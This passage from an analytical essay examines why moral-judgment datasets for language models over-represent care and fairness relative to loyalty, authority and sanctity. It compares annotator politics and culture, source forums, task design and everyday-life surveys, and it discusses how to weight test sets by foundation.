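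Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025), in *That is Unacceptable*, came closer to comparing moral priorities. They gave the MFQ to 57 students, activists and researchers, mostly in Europe, and split them into two groups by score. The smaller group, of 16 people, put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Everyone then rated YouTube comments about six celebrity scandals from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable).

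Both groups gave the comments an average rating of 2.03, but they differed somewhat on individual scandals. The largest difference was over Ellen DeGeneres, whom former staff had accused of running a bullying workplace. The group with stronger binding concerns gave comments about her an average of 2.27, and the other group gave them 2.05. Moral priorities therefore made some difference in particular cases, but not in the overall average. Here too, the annotators rated acceptability and did not label foundations.

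### How much a different pool could change

Without foundation labels sorted by politics, nobody knows how differently liberals and conservatives use them. It is still possible to work out how large the difference would have to be. Suppose that conservatives produce a share *c* of all annotations, that binding foundations make up a share *B*₁ of the labels conservatives choose, and that they make up a share *B*₂ of everyone else's. If both groups choose the same number of labels per rule, the binding share of the whole dataset is

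*S* = *c* × *B*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *B*₂

If the pool changes and the people in it label as before, the binding share changes by

change in *S* = change in *c* × (*B*₁ − *B*₂)

The overall share of binding labels shifts by the change in conservatives' share of annotations multiplied by the gap between the two groups' rates of binding labels. Suppose, as an invented example, that 45% of conservatives' labels are binding, compared with 30% of everyone else's, a gap of 15 points. If conservatives supply 22% of annotations, as in the Moral Integrity Corpus, 33.3% of all labels are binding. If they supply 50%, the figure rises to 37.5%, an increase of 0.28 × 15, or 4.2 points.

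The table shows the same calculation for other invented gaps.

| Gap between the groups | Shift if conservatives go from 22% to 50% | Shift if they go from 22% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.4 points | 3.9 points |
| 15 points | 4.2 points | 11.7 points |
| 30 points | 8.4 points | 23.4 points |
| 60 points | 16.8 points | 46.8 points |

A politically balanced pool of annotators could not raise the binding share of labels from 33.3% to 60%, the share if all five foundations were equally common. If conservatives chose only binding labels, about 14.5% of everyone else's labels would have to be binding to produce the original 33.3%. A half-conservative pool would then reach only 57%.

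The same formula applies to writing rules if *B*₁ and *B*₂ refer to the labels on the rules each group wrote. In the Moral Integrity Corpus, annotators labelled their own rules, so comparing conservative and liberal workers there would capture how annotators affect the total through both the rules they write and the labels they choose.

Majority voting can increase the effect of the annotator pool's political makeup. If every conservative would choose a label and nobody else would, three annotators from a pool that is 22% conservative would give it a majority about 12% of the time. In a half-conservative pool, it would win 50% of the time. That is a shift of 38 percentage points, compared with 28 if every vote counts separately. But a label that divides people so completely must be rare.

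Rebalancing the annotator pool would also add moderates, whose MFQ scores favor care and fairness too. A pool that matched the American public would probably still favor these foundations, but less strongly.

### Liberals and conservatives on concrete cases

There is good reason to expect the gap to be small. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations When Making Moral Judgments*, Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues (2013) asked 100 social science professors to rate 40 of the most influential people of the twentieth century, from Mother Teresa to Hitler, on how far they had promoted or undermined each of the five foundations. Of the studies that compare political groups, this one comes closest to foundation labelling, because the professors had to judge which moral concerns were involved, not whether they approved.

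Strong liberals and strong conservatives gave very similar answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.98 for authority, 0.91 for sanctity, 0.90 for loyalty, 0.89 for care and 0.84 for fairness. On a scale from -2 to 2, strong liberals would rate Ronald Reagan's promotion of authority at 1.45 and strong conservatives at 1.51. The two groups agreed slightly more on the binding foundations, where annotators are supposed to differ, than on the individualizing ones.

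These correlations come from a statistical model. Few of the professors were conservative, so the figures for strong conservatives rest on a small number of people. The task also differed from annotation because the professors had to rate every foundation for every person. A liberal who would never have thought of Reagan in terms of authority still had to consider it, whereas annotators for Social-Chem-101 could tick whichever foundations came to mind, or none. Liberals and conservatives may recognize authority equally well when asked about it but differ in how often they bring it up.

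Frimer and colleagues also asked other people how moral the 40 figures were, and politics mattered more in these ratings. Among 177 professors, the ratings of strong liberals and strong conservatives correlated at only 0.35. Among 222 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform that supplied the annotators for Social-Chem-101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus, the correlation was 0.76. People disagreed most about authority. Liberal professors gave lower ratings to figures who had promoted it, while it made no difference to conservative professors' ratings. Annotators' politics may therefore affect the verdicts in a moral dataset more than they affect its mix of foundations.

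Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, tested ordinary wrongs on a much larger scale. They showed pairs of short scenarios to 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States and asked which was worse. In one pair, a man lies about how many days he has taken off work, and another man punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain. Each of the 74 scenarios described a violation of one foundation.

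The left and the right ranked the scenarios very similarly, with a correlation of 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States. The correlation was 0.82 even between strong liberals and strong conservatives in the United States. It was lowest, at 0.63, between the two extremes in Britain, where few people belong to either.

Blumenau and Lauderdale then repeated this kind of comparison with statements from the MFQ and another American sample. The correlation between left and right fell to 0.37, and between the two extremes it was close to zero. People disagree much more about abstract moral principles than about particular acts. This weakens the case built on the Moral Integrity Corpus, because the evidence about the annotators' priorities comes from the MFQ, but the annotators' job was to respond to particular conversations.

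Respondents on both sides also judged the sanctity scenarios about as bad as the care and fairness scenarios, and worse than the loyalty and authority ones. American annotators will apparently object to degrading behavior whatever their politics. If sanctity is still the rarest label in a dataset, the annotators may have seen few cases of it.

The scenarios avoided openly political subjects, which may have hidden some disagreement. In two experiments with 958 participants, Voelkel and Brandt (2018, *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*) found that the effect of ideology depends on which group the question is about. Loyalty to the army and loyalty to a trade union might well appeal to different people. This is a serious concern for the Reddit and Twitter corpora, which contain a lot of political argument, but less so for Social-Chem-101, where a typical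 situation is uninviting a friend from a wedding.

Like most of the other studies, this one measured how wrong people think an act is rather than which foundation they would assign to it. The results make a 60-point gap in labelling hard to believe, but they don't rule out a gap of 10 or 15 points.

### Annotators from other cultures

Defenders of the annotator explanation can reply that American politics covers a narrow range of moral views. A liberal and a conservative from Ohio grew up with much the same laws, schools and television, and neither is likely to share the mourning rules of Richard Shweder's Brahmin informants. If all the annotators overlook the same concerns, comparing liberals with conservatives will not reveal it. Britain and the United States are too similar for Blumenau and Lauderdale's results to answer this objection.

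Under the same formula, recruiting annotators globally could have a larger effect. Nearly all the annotators of the two rule-of-thumb datasets were long-term residents of the United States, so a global pool would replace most of them. If half the annotations came from people whose binding share was 30 points higher, the total would rise by 15 points, more than three times the 4.2 points from balancing American politics. Surveys across cultures do find large differences in how much people care about the binding foundations, but the 30-point gap in labelling is hypothetical, and no study described here has measured the actual gap. *NLPositionality* comes closest. It found lower correlations for several regions, but it measured approval and had few raters from those regions.

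The cultural version of the explanation is therefore more plausible than the political one, but it has been tested less. The effect of annotators' culture would also be limited by the situations they are given. A Brahmin annotator in India, hired to write rules for Social-Chem-101, would receive the same Reddit titles and Dear Abby headlines as everyone else. They might see a duty to elders in a quarrel over a wedding where an American saw only hurt feelings, but they could not write a rule about mourning customs unless one of the situations gave them a reason to.

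## The view that source platforms and task design produce it

Annotators can only respond to the situations they are given, so the researchers may have produced most of the imbalance before annotation began. On this view, the researchers took their material from places where people discuss private conflicts, then narrowed it with instructions and filters.

### What the four sources contain

The 104,000 situations in Social-Chem-101 come from four places. The samples below are among those that Forbes and colleagues print.

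| Source | Situations | Typical content | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/confessions | 32,000 | Secrets and private feelings | "I'm scared of being a dad" |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 30,000 | Conflicts in which the writer may be at fault | "not wanting to do household chores" |
| ROCStories | 30,000 | Sentences from short everyday stories | "They had so many questions that I couldn't answer." |
| Dear Abby | 12,000 | Readers' problems with family, friends and guests | "Pushy Party Guests Make Themselves Too Much at Home" |

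Someone who fasts during Ramadan or salutes an officer seldom wonders whether they behaved badly, so r/AmItheAsshole has few posts about duties that a group takes for granted, even when those duties matter a lot to the group.

r/confessions looks like a better source of sanctity, since people confess to things they find shameful or disgusting. But Forbes and colleagues used keywords to remove the most hateful and disturbing posts, and let workers skip any situation they marked as sexual, dark or controversial. This will have removed some violence too, which belongs to care. Sexual shame, however, is one of the few subjects on these forums that readily brings up sanctity.

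The researchers kept only sentences from ROCStories that were likely to mention two people. This filter would usually exclude a sentence about someone who eats forbidden food alone or skips a prayer.

The gaps are only partial. Military service and duties to elders do appear in Forbes and colleagues' dataset, but as problems in someone's private life. Of the five randomly chosen Dear Abby headlines they print, one is about a breakup letter to a soldier that could endanger his comrades, and another is about a mother who will not move out of the house. None of the 20 random samples from the four sources involves worship, although 20 is a tiny number out of 104,000.

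### The same annotators on different forums

The same people have to label text from different places to separate the effect of the source from that of the annotators. For the Reddit corpus, Trager and colleagues had a team of five trained annotators label comments from a dozen forums. The table uses their majority-vote counts and leaves out three samples with fewer than 70 foundation labels each. Equality and proportionality both count as fairness.

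| Forum | Care and fairness labels per 100 comments | Loyalty, authority and sanctity labels per 100 comments | Binding share of all foundation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/AmItheAsshole | 44.1 | 10.8 | 20% |
| r/antiwork | 36.0 | 9.1 | 20% |
| r/confession | 33.9 | 9.5 | 22% |
| r/relationship_advice | 47.2 | 13.7 | 22% |
| r/Conservative (US politics) | 27.0 | 13.4 | 33% |
| r/worldnews | 21.1 | 12.9 | 38% |
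| r/europe | 15.2 | 11.3 | 43% |
| r/politics | 19.2 | 14.5 | 43% |
| r/neoliberal | 10.8 | 10.6 | 50% |

Under the same labelling method, the binding share is 20% on r/AmItheAsshole and 50% on r/neoliberal. A subreddit's subject also seems to matter more than its users' politics, because r/Conservative has a lower binding share than r/politics.

Label rates complicate the usual version of the source explanation. Binding concerns are about equally common on every forum, at 9 to 15 labels per 100 comments, while care and fairness range from 11 to 47. r/AmItheAsshole has as many binding labels per 100 comments as r/neoliberal but four times as many for care and fairness, so its imbalance comes from an abundance of care and fairness concerns.

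Discussions of private quarrels get fewer authority labels than political discussions, but more loyalty and sanctity labels. Authority gets 2.3 labels per 100 comments on r/relationship_advice and 6.6 on r/europe, while loyalty gets 7.2 and 4.0, and sanctity gets 4.1 and 0.7.

The mix of foundations in these figures may be more even than in ordinary comments, because Trager and colleagues picked half of the comments for their moral vocabulary and set the cutoff separately for each foundation. An authority label can also mean that someone is attacking a leader. The corpus includes no religious or military forums, so it can't be used to estimate how much loyalty or sanctity such a source would add.

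r/AmItheAsshole supplies 29% of the situations in Social-Chem-101, which allows a rough estimate of what a change of source could do. Suppose the rules written from its situations have a binding share of 20%, like the comments, and the researchers replace it with a source at 50%. If every situation produces the same number of labels, the binding share of the whole dataset rises by 0.29 × 30, or almost 9 points. That is about twice the 4.2 points from balancing the annotators' politics in the earlier example. Replacing r/confessions as well, on the same assumptions, would bring the increase to about 17 points.

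### Topics on Twitter and in the news

The makeup of the Twitter corpus also depends on which topics its makers chose. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) lists the corpus's seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, the 2016 presidential election, hate speech, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. Skórski and Landowska report that each contributes about 5,000 tweets. The overall figure of 31% for loyalty is therefore an average over seven public controversies and disasters, with roughly equal weights. Replacing one topic where 20% of tweets concern loyalty with another where 55% do would raise that figure by five percentage points.

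Evidence from other tweets suggests that the topic affects the mix of moral foundations. *Mapping Moral Valence of Tweets Following the Killing of George Floyd* (2021) measured how closely the vocabulary of tweets about Black Lives Matter matched the virtues and vices of each foundation. Authority was among the most active foundations, along with care and fairness, and for all three the vocabulary was closer to the vices than to the virtues. This makes sense for a movement that criticizes the police.

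However, care can remain prominent even when a topic seems to call for sanctity. *Quantifying moral foundations from various topics on Twitter conversations* (Kaur and Sasahara, 2016) analyzed tweets about abortion, homosexuality, immigration, religion and immorality in general. Sanctity was the most distinct from the other foundations, but care still dominated conversations about immorality. Both studies inferred the foundations from vocabulary, without human labels, so their rankings are less certain than those from the Reddit corpus.

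Forbes and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, on Social-Chem-101 and had it write and label a rule of thumb for each of 50,000 political headlines from 2018. They then correlated the labels with left-to-right ratings of each outlet's politics.

| Foundation | Correlation with a right-leaning source |
|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.050 |
| Care | −0.033 |
| Loyalty | 0.026 |
| Sanctity | 0.014 |
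| Authority | Not significant |

The directions of the correlations match the survey findings of Graham and colleagues, except that authority shows no effect. But the correlations are very small. The square of 0.05 is 0.0025, so an outlet's politics accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in the fairness label. Such small effects are statistically significant only because the sample is so large. With 50,000 headlines, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√50,000, or 0.004.

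Errors in the model's labels probably shrink the correlations somewhat. The bigger limitation is that all the headlines are political. The study therefore gives evidence that an outlet's leaning makes little difference when the subject stays the same, as in the comparison of r/Conservative with r/politics. It doesn't test headlines from non-political sources, such as a parish newsletter.

### What the task asks for

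The instruction in Social-Chem-101 to write as if for a five-year-old favors rules that need no background. A small child can understand "don't hit", but a rule about who may take communion makes sense only to someone who knows the church. The instruction still leaves room for the binding foundations, since parents tell small children to listen to their teacher and be polite to their grandparents. The rules also had to apply beyond the original situation, so a worker might turn a soldier's duty to his unit into a friend's duty to his friends.

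The examples may also have affected how workers labelled the rules. Neither the authority example (walking away from a boss) nor the sanctity example (urinating in a public pool) involves religion. A worker labelling a rule about covering one's head in a temple would have to decide whether it belongs in the same category as urinating in a pool, and might choose authority instead because the description of authority mentions tradition. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that such brief instructions are one reason for the noisy labels in Social-Chem-101. But the examples for care and fairness are just as mild, so the examples cannot explain why workers chose those two so often.

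The list of categories can even raise the share of binding labels. Social-Chem-101 has no liberty label, and its annotators put a rule against controlling what a partner does with their body under authority. Ziems and colleagues included a liberty label and use the same sentence as a model example of it. The rule therefore counts as binding in Social-Chem-101 but not in their dataset.

The Moral Integrity Corpus also defines authority more broadly, to include privacy and public order. In its qualifying test, the correct label for sharing medical information without permission was authority. Social-Chem-101 defines authority more narrowly, as deference to tradition or legitimate authority, and an annotator using that definition could easily have chosen care or no label.

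Ziems and colleagues chose their conversations in several steps:

1. They started with almost five million questions from r/AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions.
2. They kept a question only if it and its top answer each contained a word from a moral foundations dictionary and a strongly subjective word. This left 217,700, or about 4%.
3. Three chatbots answered every question, which made 653,100 pairs.
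4. The researchers kept replies that contained a dictionary word and that a classifier rated as moral, understandable and relevant. This left 93,542 pairs, from which they drew a random subset for annotation.

A filter like this finds arguments about killing or stealing well, but it is worse at finding duties that people describe in plain language. "Should I move back now that Dad can't drive?" is about what a child owes a parent, but it has little overtly moral vocabulary. It is harder to tell whether the filter favors care overall, because a question could pass with a word from any foundation. Comparing a sample of the rejected questions with those that passed would answer this.

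r/AskReddit also attracts hypothetical questions, which can bring in subjects that rarely come up in personal disputes. One person asked whether people would still attend services if a tax on religion led to entrance fees. The resulting rule, that it is good to be involved in a community of faith, has labels for both loyalty and sanctity.

### How one skew spreads

Many newer datasets reuse these situations and rules. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 datasets for testing the moral judgment of language models. It found that 27 were linked to one another, and traced most of the derived ones to ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101. All three rely mainly on Reddit and crowdworkers.

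A single post can travel a long way through these links:

1. Someone describes a quarrel on r/AmItheAsshole, and Lourie and colleagues collect the post for Scruples.
2. Forbes and colleagues take the title from that collection, discard the readers' votes, and have crowdworkers write and label a rule of thumb about it.
3. The makers of *Moral Stories* (2021) take the rule from Social-Chem-101, and crowdworkers add a more detailed scenario around it.
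4. The makers of *Histoires Morales* (2025) translate the stories into French and use a language model to adapt details such as names and places.

The rules behind the French stories come from American crowdworkers and mostly American sources, although the stories may seem to test a model on French norms. The story writers in the third step could invent new settings, but they had to illustrate the rule they received.

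Links between datasets can also give a single post extra weight when the datasets are combined. The Commonsense Norm Bank, which researchers used to train the moral judgment model Delphi, combines Social-Chem-101, *Moral Stories*, ETHICS, Scruples and a dataset on social bias. A post from r/AmItheAsshole can enter it as an anecdote from Scruples, as a rule from Social-Chem-101, and as a story built on that rule. Because the datasets share material, an imbalance that appears in all five is closer to a single finding than to five independent ones.

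Researchers who reuse a dataset can make the skew worse by filtering its rules. Forbes and colleagues had annotators mark each rule as morality, a social norm, advice or a plain description, and suggested that later users might filter on these categories. Suppose a dataset has eight care rules for every sanctity rule. If annotators tend to see rules about cleanliness as etiquette, a morality filter might keep half of the care rules but only a quarter of the sanctity rules, which would double the ratio to 16 to 1.

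Clausen and colleagues list 18 datasets as independent, with material that includes text-based games, film scripts and Human Rights Watch articles. Different sources do not necessarily contain more about loyalty, authority or sanctity. The Human Rights Watch articles, for example, are likely to be about harm and injustice almost by definition.

The Chinese dataset CMoralEval is a more promising alternative because it takes its situations from television programs about moral questions, newspaper sections on morality and academic papers. But its makers also used rules from Social-Chem-101 as models when generating new ones. Clausen and colleagues classify the dataset by source and ethical theory, so their classification does not show whether its mix of moral foundations differs from that of the Reddit datasets.

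### Loyalty under other names

The main objection to the source explanation is that users may often raise binding concerns without using words like "loyalty" or "duty". A quarrel about babysitting, for example, can also be about what people owe their family.

Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) studied 369,161 posts from r/AmItheAsshole in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*. They derived 29 types of dilemma from the posts rather than starting from moral foundations. People coded 5,090 posts, and an algorithm was trained to code the rest. A post could belong to several types.

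The most common type, in 44% of posts, was doing something the other person in a relationship disapproved of. Another 24% involved failing to do what the other person wanted or expected, and 9% involved a broken promise. Mothers appear in more than 28,000 posts, and failing to meet expectations is a more common theme in those posts than in posts about boyfriends, so the forum clearly does cover duties to parents.

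Yudkin and colleagues consider such obligations related to loyalty but distinct from it. A woman who refuses to lend her sister a car may be letting down her family or just turning down a favor. Still, if only a quarter of the posts in the largest category involved loyalty, that would be 11% of all posts. In the Reddit corpus, annotators labeled 4% of comments from the same forum as involving loyalty. Posts and comments are different kinds of text, but a broader definition of loyalty could easily produce a gap of this size.

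The researchers also compared their types with scores from the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary. One type, failing to meet a relationship's expectations, correlated at less than 0.1 with every foundation. They conclude that everyday moral experience does not reduce to the foundations. That may be right, but the dictionary is a word list, and word lists are so bad at recognizing foundations that these low correlations are weak evidence that loyalty is absent.

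Two posts about weddings show what can happen to binding concerns after someone raises them. In one, from Social-Chem-101, the writer wants to uninvite a friend who has been badmouthing the marriage. This is a fairly clear case of disloyalty. Forbes and colleagues print three rules that workers wrote about it:

- People who pay for a celebration may invite whoever they want.
- It is reasonable to withdraw an invitation from someone who is no longer a friend.
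- It is tacky to tell people they can't come after inviting them.

None of these rules condemns the friend for talking behind the couple's back, although that concern was present in the source. A worker could have written that friends should not badmouth each other's marriages, and an annotator would probably have labelled that rule as loyalty.

In the other post Nguyen and colleagues analyze, a Catholic groom invites his atheist friends to the party but not the ceremony because he thinks the ceremony would bore them. One of them takes offense. The groom asks only whether he is being rude, but readers also discussed religion and respect. They left 397 comments on his side and 471 against him. According to Mformer, the comments against him were more likely to involve fairness, authority and sanctity, while those defending him were more likely to involve care. The two sides did not differ significantly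 in loyalty.

Nguyen and colleagues' analysis with Mformer cannot show how common binding concerns are on the forum as a whole. They counted a foundation as present in the top-scoring fifth of comments for that foundation, which makes all five foundations equally common. Their finding that loyalty is prominent in posts about family and marriage relies on the same kind of cutoff. It shows that these posts involve loyalty more than other posts do, but not necessarily more than they involve care.

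The Reddit forum's focus on relationships probably doesn't come mainly from its unusual users. Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 people, chosen to match the US population, to describe an experience that made them worry they were in the wrong. The frequencies of the 29 types of experience in their answers correlated at 0.73 with those on Reddit. In the survey, the most common type was unintended harm, while on Reddit it was doing something the other person disapproves of. But in both samples, three of the top four types were about obligations in relationships.

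However, both groups were answering much the same question. Asking people when they doubted their own behavior mostly brings up awkward moments with people they know. If Yudkin and colleagues had asked participants what they owe their country, or what they would refuse to do for any amount of money, the answers might have been very different.

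## The view that the datasets match everyday moral life

Researchers can sample moral experience less selectively by interrupting people at random moments and asking whether anything moral or immoral has just happened. If care and fairness dominate those answers too, the imbalance in the datasets may need no special explanation, because the annotations and forum posts would reflect how often each concern comes up in everyday life.

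### Reports from ordinary days

For *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their smartphones five times a day for three days, at random times between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Each time, participants reported whether they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. If they had, they described it in their own words.

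Of the participants' 13,240 reports, 28.9% described a moral or immoral event. The researchers sorted these 3,828 events into the five foundations, liberty, and two categories they added after reading the descriptions: honesty and self-discipline. Care accounted for 50.6% of events, fairness for 13.9%, honesty for 12.8%, authority for 5.6%, sanctity for 5.2%, loyalty for 4.8%, self-discipline for 3.8% and liberty for 3.3%. About one report in 7 described a care event, and about one in 72 described a loyalty event.

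The table compares these events with the r/AmItheAsshole comments from the Reddit corpus, labelled by majority vote. Both columns include only the five foundations.

| Foundation | Daily events | r/AmItheAsshole comments |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 63% | 47% |
| Fairness | 17% | 33% |
| Loyalty | 6% | 8% |
| Authority | 7% | 7% |
| Sanctity | 6% | 5% |
| All binding foundations | 19% | 20% |

The binding shares are almost identical, although the two samples have little in common. Nearly two-thirds of the events that participants witnessed or experienced themselves took place in public settings, whereas the forum is mostly about family, partners and friends. Forum posters also want a verdict on a quarrel, which the participants did not. The similarity of the shares is the best evidence that the datasets match daily life. By the same standard, the Reddit corpus as a whole has too many binding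 labels, at 31% by majority vote.

The agreement is weaker for single foundations. Fairness's share is twice as large on the forum as among daily events, and the honesty category probably explains much of the difference. If honesty counts as fairness, fairness makes up 29% of daily events. But the qualifying test for the Moral Integrity Corpus classed lying as a breach of loyalty. Under that rule, loyalty would be more common than fairness in daily life, and the binding share would be 31% instead of 19%.

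Conservatives reported more events about loyalty, authority and sanctity than liberals did, while liberals reported more about fairness, honesty and liberty. Hofmann and colleagues describe these differences as a matter of nuance, which fits the small political gaps other researchers found when people judged concrete cases.

### Recorded conversations and private posts

People who know that they will get phone surveys about morality may start looking for moral events. Someone who held a door open might not have thought of it as a moral act until the survey arrived. This would increase the number of events people report, and could also increase the share that involve care, since small kindnesses are easy to find in almost any hour.

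In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) raised the concern about inflated reports and tried to avoid the problem by recording people. For comparison, they first asked 354 online workers to estimate how much of their conversation touched on morality. The average estimate was 25.2%. The workers also estimated how much of this moral talk involved each foundation, and their answers were fairly even: 33.5% for care, 20.5% for fairness, 17.8% for loyalty, 16.5% for authority and 15.5% for sanctity.

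The recordings came from 542 people in the United States who carried an app that turned on for short periods throughout the day. Trained assistants read all 50,961 transcribed snippets and found moral content in only 4.7% of them. That figure includes the 0.8% whose only moral content was general words like "right" and "wrong".

Care was again the most common foundation, but sanctity came ahead of fairness. Atari and colleagues attribute this mainly to one of their four groups, 208 adults recorded before and after an eight-week meditation course that may have encouraged spiritual talk. The other groups were also unusual: breast cancer patients and their partners, people who had recently separated from a spouse, and adults over 65. The researchers used these recordings because they already had access to them.

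The sanctity count also depends on whether disgust is enough to make a remark moral. In one snippet labelled as degradation, someone just says "Ew" and that something looks disgusting. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* had the same problem with conversations between children and their caretakers, where most of the sanctity remarks were about physical dirt. A parent who tells a toddler that a spoon is dirty may be teaching an early form of sanctity or may only want the toddler to use a clean one. Care has a similar problem, since the assistants gave a care label to a snippet in which someone says "I love you".

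For their last study, Atari and colleagues trained a classifier on hand-labelled Facebook posts and ran it on 111,886 private ones. It detected moral content in 2.2% of them. Fairness made up 47.5% of that content and care 31.4%, while loyalty, authority and sanctity were much less common.

Care was 3.6 times as common as fairness in the phone reports, while on Facebook fairness was 1.5 times as common as care. In the recorded conversations, fairness was less common than sanctity. A dataset cannot match all of these results at once. Care was common and loyalty much rarer under each method, so a moderate imbalance in a dataset is unsurprising, but the results do not establish target percentages.

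### What the phone reports leave out

Each event in the phone study counts toward only one category, so the eight shares add up to 100%. Suppose a son insults his father. The insult hurts the father, which makes it a care event, but it also shows disrespect to a parent. A coder who has to choose one category will often choose care. If coders could record more than one, and only 10% of the care events also involved loyalty, loyalty would rise from 4.8% of events to 9.9%. Social-Chem-101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus allow several labels per rule, so their shares are not strictly comparable with those from the phone study.

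The phone study also included good deeds, which made up slightly more than half of the events. Care was especially common among them, so its share of the bad deeds must be lower than 50.6%. Since moral datasets are largely about whether someone did something wrong, the bad deeds alone would be a better comparison.

A subtler objection is that people can follow a moral rule all day without having anything to report. An observant Muslim who doesn't drink has no event to describe at 4 p.m., and neither does an employee who never contradicts the boss. Atari and colleagues similarly suggest that morality may guide people by limiting what seems possible to them. But the same applies to care and fairness, since most people also get through the day without hitting anyone or stealing anything. The objection shows that events are a poor measure of how much morality shapes behavior, but not that they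 undercount the binding foundations in particular.

Geography is a more serious limitation. All the participants in the phone study lived in the United States or Canada, and all those in the recordings and the Facebook study lived in the United States. Atari and colleagues warn against generalizing to societies that enforce norms more strictly and place more value on conformity and obedience. They suggest that people in such societies may often talk about the norms they follow to show that they conform. The same phone study might collect many more reports about elders, fasting and family honor in Cairo than in Chicago. The existing studies therefore support, at most, the claim that the datasets match North American moral life.

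### How often a concern arises and how much it matters

Even if a dataset exactly matched everyday moral life, that would not show how much loyalty it should contain, because people can care a great deal about things that seldom happen. A parent may never have to decide whether to turn their child in to the police, and a spouse's affair may take up only one hour in ten years of phone reports.

Survey scores give a rough idea of the difference. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, report the average scores of 1,282 Norwegians from a web panel that slightly overrepresents the highly educated. The Norwegian version scores answers from 1 to 6, so each foundation's total ranges from 6 to 36. The last column shows where each score falls in that range, from 0% (lowest possible) to 100% (highest possible).

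| Foundation | Share of daily events | Norwegian MFQ score | Position on the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 63% | 26.7 | 69% |
| Fairness | 17% | 27.0 | 70% |
| Loyalty | 6% | 21.6 | 52% |
| Authority | 7% | 22.0 | 53% |
| Sanctity | 6% | 20.0 | 47% |

The binding foundations score only 5 to 7 points below care and fairness. This gap is much smaller than the gap in frequency, since care events are about ten times as common as loyalty or sanctity events. In *Moral Intuitions and Political Orientations among Norwegian Voters* (2024), Enstad and Finseraas, who translated the questionnaire and collected these answers, describe the difference in scores between the two groups as a clear divide. They also found that the difference was smaller among right-wing respondents.

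The columns come from different countries, but that matters less here than it might because, after an adjustment for the numbering, the Norwegian averages are within 1.5 points of those for politically moderate Americans.

Fairness shows even more clearly than loyalty that how often a value comes up doesn't measure how much it matters. It accounts for far fewer daily events than care, yet Norwegians score it slightly higher. Few people would conclude from the phone reports that fairness matters less than a third as much as care, and the same reasoning should apply to loyalty.

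MFQ scores also have weaknesses as a measure of importance. It is easy to rate a concern as highly relevant, and people may not act on it. A defender of natural frequencies could propose a stricter measure, such as how wrong people think an act is when it happens. Such ratings exist for the Moral Foundations Vignettes, 116 one-sentence violations that psychologists wrote for research. *M³oralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the averages on a scale from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong): 2.81 for sanctity, 2.80 for fairness, 2.79 for care, 2.34 for authority and 1.99 for loyalty.

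Multiplying each foundation's share of daily events by its wrongness rating lowers the binding share from 19% to 17%, so by this measure severity does not make up for rarity. But the ratings depend on which violations the psychologists chose to write. Their loyalty cases include an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year, and a soldier who sold his unit's position would have been rated more wrong. Blumenau and Lauderdale, who used 74 of these vignettes, point out that no set of violations can be representative because nobody can define the population of possible violations.

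### Frequency and coverage in a test

Whether a test should follow natural frequencies depends partly on what its score is for. Take an invented model that judges 95% of care and fairness cases correctly but only 60% of loyalty, authority and sanctity cases. Among the daily events that fit one of the five foundations, care and fairness make up 64.5 of every 80.1. Weighted by these frequencies, the model's overall accuracy is

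(64.5 × 95% + 15.6 × 60%) / 80.1 ≈ 88%

If all five foundations count equally, it is

(2 × 95% + 3 × 60%) / 5 = 74%

A second model that was right 88% of the time on every foundation would tie with the first on the frequency-weighted test and beat it by 14 points on the equally weighted one. Someone who saw only the frequency-weighted scores would have no reason to prefer either model, even though the first does little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about loyalty.

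Equal weights are not neutral either, because they depend on how many categories the theory has. The MFQ-2, for example, splits fairness into equality and proportionality. If the model scores 95% on both, this split raises the equal-weighted result from 74% to 77.5% without any change in the model.

The frequency-weighted score estimates how often the model would be right about the moral events of an average North American day. The questions people ask a model differ from those events, because people are more likely to ask about things that worry them than about routine acts such as holding a door open. A model also has many users. If they asked it a million moral questions a day in the proportions of the phone study, about 48,000 would concern loyalty, so a weakness that seldom affects any one person would still produce thousands of bad answers.

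Natural proportions also leave few rare cases to measure. A test with 1,000 daily events would contain about 48 on loyalty. The standard error, which indicates how far a measured accuracy typically strays from the true one by chance, is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the true accuracy and *n* the number of items. With an accuracy of 60% and 48 items, it is about 7 points. A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 46% to 74%, so the test could not distinguish a model that guesses from one that is right most of the time. With 200 loyalty items, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points and the interval narrows to 53–67%.

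A balanced test of 1,000 items would have 200 for each foundation. This reduces the number of care items from about 506 to 200, but at 95% accuracy the standard error for care only grows from 1.0 to 1.5 points. The tester can also estimate the frequency-weighted score by multiplying each foundation's accuracy by its share of daily events and adding the results. In the invented example, that estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 points, the same as one from the 1,000 events in natural proportions. A balanced test can therefore measure both the accuracy on each foundation and the frequency-weighted score, while a test in natural proportions measures only the frequency-weighted score well.

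This argument is about small test sets. Social-Chem-101 has 292,000 rules of thumb, so even if only 4.8% involved loyalty, there would be about 14,000 loyalty rules. Researchers could draw the loyalty items for a balanced test from these, provided that the labels were accurate and the rules covered more than a narrow range of situations.

### Test sets balanced by foundation

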